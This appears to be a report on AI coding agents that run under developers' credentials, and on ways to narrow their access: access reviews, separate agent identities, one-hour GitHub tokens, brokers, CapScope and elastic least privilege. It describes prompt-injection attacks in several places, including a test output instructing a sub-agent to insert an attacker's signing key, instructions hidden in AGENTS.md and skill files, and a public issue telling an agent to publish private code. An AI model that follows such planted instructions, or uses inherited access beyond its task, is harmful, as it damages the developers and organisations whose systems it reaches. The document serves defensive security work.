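Usage data are even harder to interpret when an agent works under the developer's login. If the agent pushes code with the developer's token, GitHub attributes the push to the developer. The commit message may name the agent as a co-author, but a request to change a repository's settings has no commit message. A cloud provider's log similarly records which account or role made a request, but not whether a person or a model chose to make it.

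Suppose a developer holds 100 permissions and used 10 of them last quarter, while an agent used 15 others, including five that it tried only to get around an error. The log records all 25 under the developer's account. A reviewer who removes the other 75 makes real progress, but can't see that the developer used only 10 of the remaining 25 or that five of the 25 weren't needed for any task.

An agent can also make a stale credential look current. If it lists storage buckets every night with a key that everyone has forgotten, the key's last-used date is never more than a day old, and a search for keys unused for 90 days will miss it.

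It is unclear whether letting an agent use a developer's login satisfies PCI's rule on shared credentials, 8.2.2. The rule allows shared credentials only in exceptional circumstances and requires that every action be "attributable to an individual user". The log shows the developer's name, but the developer may not have chosen the agent's action or known about it. A company can reasonably hold developers responsible for whatever their agents do, but that doesn't help a reviewer work out what access the agent needs.

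Coding agents usually keep a history of the commands they run, which can fill part of the gap. The company would have to collect these histories from each laptop and match them by time with the logs of GitHub, AWS and other services. The match would be imperfect because one command can start a script that makes hundreds of requests.

Giving each agent a separate identity would make the logs much clearer. Parkinson and colleagues cite industry guidance that recommends this, but they add that it is often hard to do for general-purpose agents because their tasks vary so much.

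### Agents in identity products and standards

Some identity companies have begun to cover agents in their products and guidance. Veza has launched AI Agent Security, a product for governing agents across a company, and recommends in its report on identity and access that companies extend governance to agents and machine identities. Delinea's *PCI DSS 4.0.1 and identity security compliance* states that AI agents are subject to PCI's requirements for application and system accounts. Both companies sell products that customers might buy because of these publications.

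Delinea's reading makes sense for an agent with its own account. The agent would fall under 7.2.5.1, and the organisation could choose how often to review it. But neither 7.2.4 nor 7.2.5.1 mentions AI agents. An agent that runs under a developer's login has no application account to review, so 7.2.4 would cover its access only as part of the developer's.

The same split appears in existing products. In a 2024 guide, Microsoft recommends the access reviews in Entra, its identity service, to meet requirement 7.2.4, but for 7.2.5.1 it refers customers to separate guidance on governing service accounts. Okta's instructions for reviewers likewise concern a user's access. A company could therefore review the same coding agent under two procedures, depending on whether it runs on a laptop or in a build pipeline.

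NIST is working on overlays that adapt the controls in SP 800-53 to AI systems, and it published a concept paper for comment in August 2025. According to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), one volume will cover the use of single agents and of several agents together, and the whole series is due to be final in 2027. Until then, organisations have to decide for themselves how AC-2 and AC-6(7) apply to agents.

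Better products for reviewing agents' access will help most with agents that have their own accounts. A coding agent that a developer starts in a terminal doesn't need its own account, so software that lists only agent accounts will miss it.

### Why it still makes sense to review developers

When a company removes one of a developer's permissions, every agent that works under the developer's login loses it too, whatever the agent's settings or sandbox. This includes sub-agents, agents from different vendors and agents the company doesn't know about. The removal also limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. Many companies already have to run access reviews, so the extra cost of using them this way is fairly low.

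An access review can remove much of the privilege that agents inherit. In the earlier example, a developer's token covered 50 repositories and gave an agent 150 repository-permission pairs. If a review shows that the developer works on only 10 of them, the company can remove the 120 pairs for the other 40 repositories from all of the developer's agents at once.

A review can reduce access to what the developer's job requires, but an agent's task usually requires far less. An agent fixing one failing test would still have 30 pairs and need only two. A review also can't remove the production access that an on-call developer needs.

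A copied password also keeps working after a review removes the permission behind it. If the developer once saved the payments database password in a `.env` file, an agent can use it until somebody changes the password. A reviewer who sees only a list of entitlements has no reason to request that change.

Adding every agent to a quarterly review would give reviewers many more lines to approve but little information about what each agent needs. A company would probably gain more by carefully reviewing developers' production access as soon as they change teams, and by replacing any shared passwords they could have copied.

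## What could replace inherited credentials, and at what cost?

Access reviews match a developer's access to their job. To limit an agent's access to a single task, a company has to give the agent something other than the developer's login. It has four main options, which it can combine.

| Option | What it changes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for the agent | The company can limit the agent without limiting the developer, and logs name the agent | The account collects permissions for many different tasks |
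| Short-lived credentials for named resources | A stolen copy opens little and soon stops working | The agent misuses the resources it was given |
| A broker that makes the authenticated call | The agent can't copy the secret | The agent sends the broker a harmful request |
| Permissions derived from the task | The agent gets roughly what this task needs | The estimate is too wide or too narrow |

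All four depend on keeping the developer's own credentials out of the agent's reach. If an agent receives a token for one repository but can still read a token for 50 repositories in the home directory, its effective authority (everything it can bring about) hasn't shrunk.

### An identity for the agent

In *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Zorz (2026) interviews Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax. Thakker would let an agent that sorts support tickets for a whole business act under its own identity alone. An agent doing a task for one engineer would also have its own identity, but each request would carry the engineer's identity too, and the agent could do only what both it and the engineer are allowed to do.

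If a developer can write to 50 repositories and the agent's account to 10, the agent can write only to repositories on both lists. The logs show both the developer's name and the agent's. When the company removes the developer's access to a repository, the agent loses it at the same time, so this arrangement keeps one of the main advantages of inheritance.

Thakker would also let the agent prepare a change to infrastructure and preview its effects, but the change would have to pass the same review as an engineer's before being applied. If the Financial Times's account of the Kiro outage is right, this rule would probably have required a person to review the deletion before it happened.

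Giving an agent its own account doesn't by itself reduce its access. If the account has write access to the same 50 repositories as the developer's login, the agent can do as much damage with either one.

### A GitHub token for one repository and one hour

A GitHub App is an identity for a program on GitHub. An administrator installs the app on chosen repositories and grants it permissions. When the program needs access, it signs a short message with the app's private key and exchanges it for an installation token. According to GitHub, the request can limit the token to particular permissions and up to 500 named repositories, and the token expires after an hour. The token can't give the program more access than the administrator granted the app.

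To let an agent fix the failing test, the program would request a token for one repository with permission to write its contents, which includes reading them. The token would cover two repository-permission pairs, plus anything a push triggers, instead of the 150 pairs in the developer's token. It would last one hour instead of 90 days.

These limits are optional. If the request lists no repositories, the token covers every repository the app can reach, and if it lists no permissions, the token gets all of the app's permissions. GitHub's sample request specifies neither, so a developer who copies it gets a token that expires quickly but may be very broad. Such a token would not have helped PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

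The private key needs more protection than the tokens, because whoever holds it can keep requesting new ones. If the key is on the laptop, the agent can request the broad token itself. Thakker similarly warns that a refresh token, which programs exchange for new access tokens, is "a long-lived secret by another name" when stored next to the agent.

### A broker that keeps the secret

A broker can hold the private key instead. OneCLI documents a gateway that does this for GitHub. When an agent sends a request to GitHub, the gateway uses the app's key to obtain a one-hour token and attaches it to the request, so the agent never receives the key or the token. The gateway also renews expired tokens automatically, which keeps long tasks running but lets the agent keep its access beyond an hour. The expiry then limits only how long a stolen token can be used.

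Some services accept only permanent keys, and Thakker considers a broker the only way to keep such a key out of the agent. But a broker that attaches the key to anything the agent sends is another confused deputy. To reduce the agent's authority, the broker must check each request, for example by allowing a push to one repository but refusing a change to that repository's settings. If several agents share one credential behind the broker, the service's logs don't show which agent made each request.

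Where the broker runs also matters. Thakker points out that a vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. Project Navi, in a response to NIST, proposes separate containers for the untrusted agent, the broker and a program that runs privileged operations.

### CapScope: a ceiling fixed before the agent reads anything

Issuing a narrow permission requires first working out what the task needs. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give this job to a language model, but let it work only from text that an attacker is unlikely to have written. Their system, CapScope, runs inside the coding agent's software and controls which files the agent can read or change and which commands it can run.

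At the start of a task, a model receives the developer's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts which permissions the task will require. Ordinary code checks the prediction, uses it to set the maximum permissions for the whole task, and stores that limit where the agent can't change it. The agent starts reading the repository only after the limit is stored.

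The main agent can pass permissions to sub-agents, each of which has its own list. A sub-agent gets a permission only if the ceiling already covers every action the permission would allow. CapScope then checks each tool call against the calling agent's list. It checks every part of a combined command, so permission to run `pytest`, a program for testing Python code, doesn't extend to `pytest && curl`.

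Suppose one sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. A manipulated test prints an official-looking instruction to put a new signing key, known to the attacker, in `src/auth/keys.py`. A single policy for the whole task would have to allow source file edits because repairing the code requires them, so the sub-agent running the tests could follow the instruction. Under CapScope, that sub-agent can run tests but can't edit source files.

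Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They hid an instruction in one of five places: a README, an `AGENTS.md` instruction file, a skill file (a reusable set of instructions), a code comment, or the test output. They ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for 300 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash.

| Rules | Injected action carried out | Repairs completed | Average time |
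|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed blocklist | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The blocklist did almost nothing, because the injected actions were ordinary ones inside the project, such as running a utility or writing a file. Fitting the policy to the task helped somewhat, but giving each agent separate permissions helped more. Under CapScope, the model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, so it had not become better at resisting injections.

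All three successful attacks came through `AGENTS.md`. Bouras and colleagues explain that an attack can succeed if a sub-agent has more permission than its job requires, or if the injected text influences how the main agent describes that job.

Seven of 75 repairs failed with CapScope and three failed without restrictions, a difference that could easily be chance. In two of the seven, the first prediction left out permission to edit the source file. In another two, the sub-agent that ran the tests suggested the right edit, but the main agent didn't pass it to a sub-agent allowed to make it. The tests passed in the remaining three, but the runs hit the 15-minute limit and counted as failures.

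The extra time may be smaller in ordinary work, because every run contained an attack, and in 27 of the 34 runs where the agent proposed the injected action, it tried more than once. The median CapScope run took 208 seconds, well below the average. However, the projects were small, and Bouras and colleagues expect that predictions could miss more permissions in large refactorings or long-running work.

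CapScope leaves the credentials on a laptop in place. If it allows `git push`, Git still uses the developer's token with all its permissions. An allowed test command also runs the project's code, which can read credential files unless a sandbox prevents it. CapScope would therefore work best with a sandbox and a token with limited permissions.

### Elastic least privilege: leases and a budget

CapScope fixes the agent's maximum permissions at the start, but a task's needs can change as the agent learns more. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and borrows others when it needs them. A separate service, the issuer, grants each addition as a lease that expires automatically. The agent's owner sets the outer limit on what the agent can borrow.

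Borrowed permissions use up a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

*s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)

where each *w* is the weight of a borrowed permission, on the same scale as before (1 for reading, 3 for writing). The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The factor *s* rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination.

In the main example, no session may combine all three of untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out or change things. The value of *s* is 1 with none of these present, 1.5 with one and 3 with two. The issuer refuses to grant the third, whatever the budget. Returning a permission doesn't reset the count, because the agent may still retain what it read.

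Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the drawbacks with an agent that fixes a failing build in a public repository. The session already contains untrusted text from public issues. The agent first borrows read access to find the fault, adds write access after six minutes, and returns both six minutes later. It could instead borrow both at the start for 20 minutes.

| Plan | Access held | Units per minute | Minutes | Cost |
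|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Read | 1.5 | 6 | 9 |
| | Read and write | 14 | 6 | 84 |
| All at once | Read and write | 12 | 20 | 240 |

The step-by-step plan totals 93 units, compared with 240. Most of the reduction comes from returning the permissions early. If an agent borrowed both permissions at the start but returned them after 12 minutes, the total would be 144 units.

These numbers come from a short simulation of a proposal, not a test with a real agent. The researchers chose the settings to make the model's behavior easy to see, and they warn against treating the result as empirical evidence.

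The same simulation includes an attack in which a public issue tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before the budget blocks more requests. When it tries to publish the code, the issuer prevents the leak by refusing the request, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

The baseline can also change over time. If an agent borrows the same permission in a large enough share of recent tasks, an audit of the grant log flags it for permanent addition, and the owner decides. The audit also flags unused baseline permissions for removal. This is more selective than a calendar-based review, but the log may include access that the agent borrowed unnecessarily. Parkinson and colleagues warn that additions that each seem reasonable can together give too much access.

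It is uncertain whether agents would try to save their budget. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, labels alone barely reduced one model's unnecessary use of powerful tools, but those labels had no budget behind them, and a real budget might work better. The issuer could enforce limits without the agent's cooperation, but only on access that goes through the issuer, so an agent could still use an old key in a home directory without spending any of its budget.

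### What narrower access costs

The most visible drawback of replacing inherited credentials is that it can block legitimate tasks. CapScope's prediction left out a necessary permission in two of 75 runs. At that rate, a developer who starts ten tasks a day would hit this problem about once every four working days. Credentials that expire quickly can also stop legitimate work. A developer posting as grossag (2024) reported that builds lasting more than an hour failed because their GitHub App token had expired, and a reply confirmed that nobody can extend the token's lifetime. The program has to request a new one during the task.

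A blocked agent can ask a person for more access, but each request makes it easier to approve the next one without thinking. NIST's *Back to the Future* compares this with attacks that flood people with login notifications until they accept one. Elastic least privilege would bundle requests, so the owner in the simulated attack sees one request for 22 private repositories instead of 22 separate ones. The bundled request should be easier to recognise as strange, though nobody has tested this on real owners.

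Before an agent's first task, a company has to create an app for GitHub alone, choose the app's permissions, protect its key and run a service that issues tokens. GitHub also refuses token requests that combine too many repositories and permissions. The company needs a different arrangement for its cloud accounts, databases and package registries. Elastic least privilege would also require it to maintain budgets and forbidden combinations, and mislabeling one tool could let a forbidden combination through.

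Other services may not offer narrow credentials. Even GitHub has functions that don't accept App tokens, although a coding agent would rarely need the documented example, creating another app from a template. MCP servers are a bigger problem. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) cites a measurement of 7,973 live remote servers in which about 41% offered their tools without authentication, so narrowing an agent's credentials would not limit its access to those tools.

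Finally, developers may put their own credentials back. If an agent's token fails shortly before a deadline, logging in with a personal account takes a minute, while changing the app's permissions may require an administrator. The agent then has both logins and can again reach all 50 repositories, though the company's records still show the narrow token. There seems to be no public figure for how often this happens, but people already borrow passwords to get around restrictions at work. NIST warns that consumers will keep sharing credentials with agents unless the "secure path" is also the "easy path", and the same is probably true of developers.

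### The case for keeping the developer's login

Inheriting credentials avoids most of these drawbacks. The developer's access already works with every tool on the laptop, nobody has to predict what access a task needs, and the company has no extra accounts to manage. NIST acknowledges that running agents under local accounts is convenient and that many developers prefer to work locally.

Inherited credentials also make responsibility simple in one sense, because whoever starts the agent answers for what it does. A separate agent account needs an owner, and companies already have many accounts whose owners have left. But NIST objects that an agent using a person's account can impersonate that person and act without their full understanding or consent. Recording both the developer's and the agent's names keeps the developer responsible while showing which actions the agent took.

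In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) recommend reusing the access rules that already exist for people, because agents can do so many things that listing every allowed action is infeasible. An employee's assistant could, for example, inherit the employee's access to documents. They still want the agent to have its own identity and to act only within limits the person has delegated. A company can therefore use the developer's permissions as an upper limit without giving the agent the developer's login.

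Letting the agent use the developer's login is reasonable when the login gives access to little, as in a hobby project with no production systems or private data. It is much harder to defend on a laptop with an open production session. A company could also combine arrangements by giving the agent a GitHub token limited to one repository, moving production credentials to a broker, and leaving access to a harmless test database as it is.

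### How far organisations have got

Official and scholarly sources describe separate agent identities as a goal more often than as normal practice. NIST says giving agents personal and company credentials has quickly become common. It also says many vendors are building registries and credentials for agents, but it gives no figures for either claim.

PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that US government agencies had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. Individual agencies may still have their own systems.

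*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented deployments in which every important action can reliably be traced to a person, kept within what that person delegated and challenged afterwards. The review can't give an adoption rate because companies don't publish most of their internal systems. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of 142 studies, similarly lists enforceable limits on a coding agent's authority among the field's open challenges.

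NIST's own work is still at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Its questions are basic, such as whether an agent's identity should last only for one task and how to issue and revoke the agent's keys. NIST took comments until 2 April, and *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses.

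In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. The guidelines are relevant to agents but not specific to them. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in NIST's series on agent identity, followed in October.

Galluzzo's November session covered a planned NCCoE project to demonstrate how organisations can identify agents and control their access. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and says feedback will help determine the scope. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses instead of AI.) Companies that want to replace inherited credentials can already use standards for short-lived tokens and delegated access, but NIST has yet to publish a finished guide to combining them for agents.
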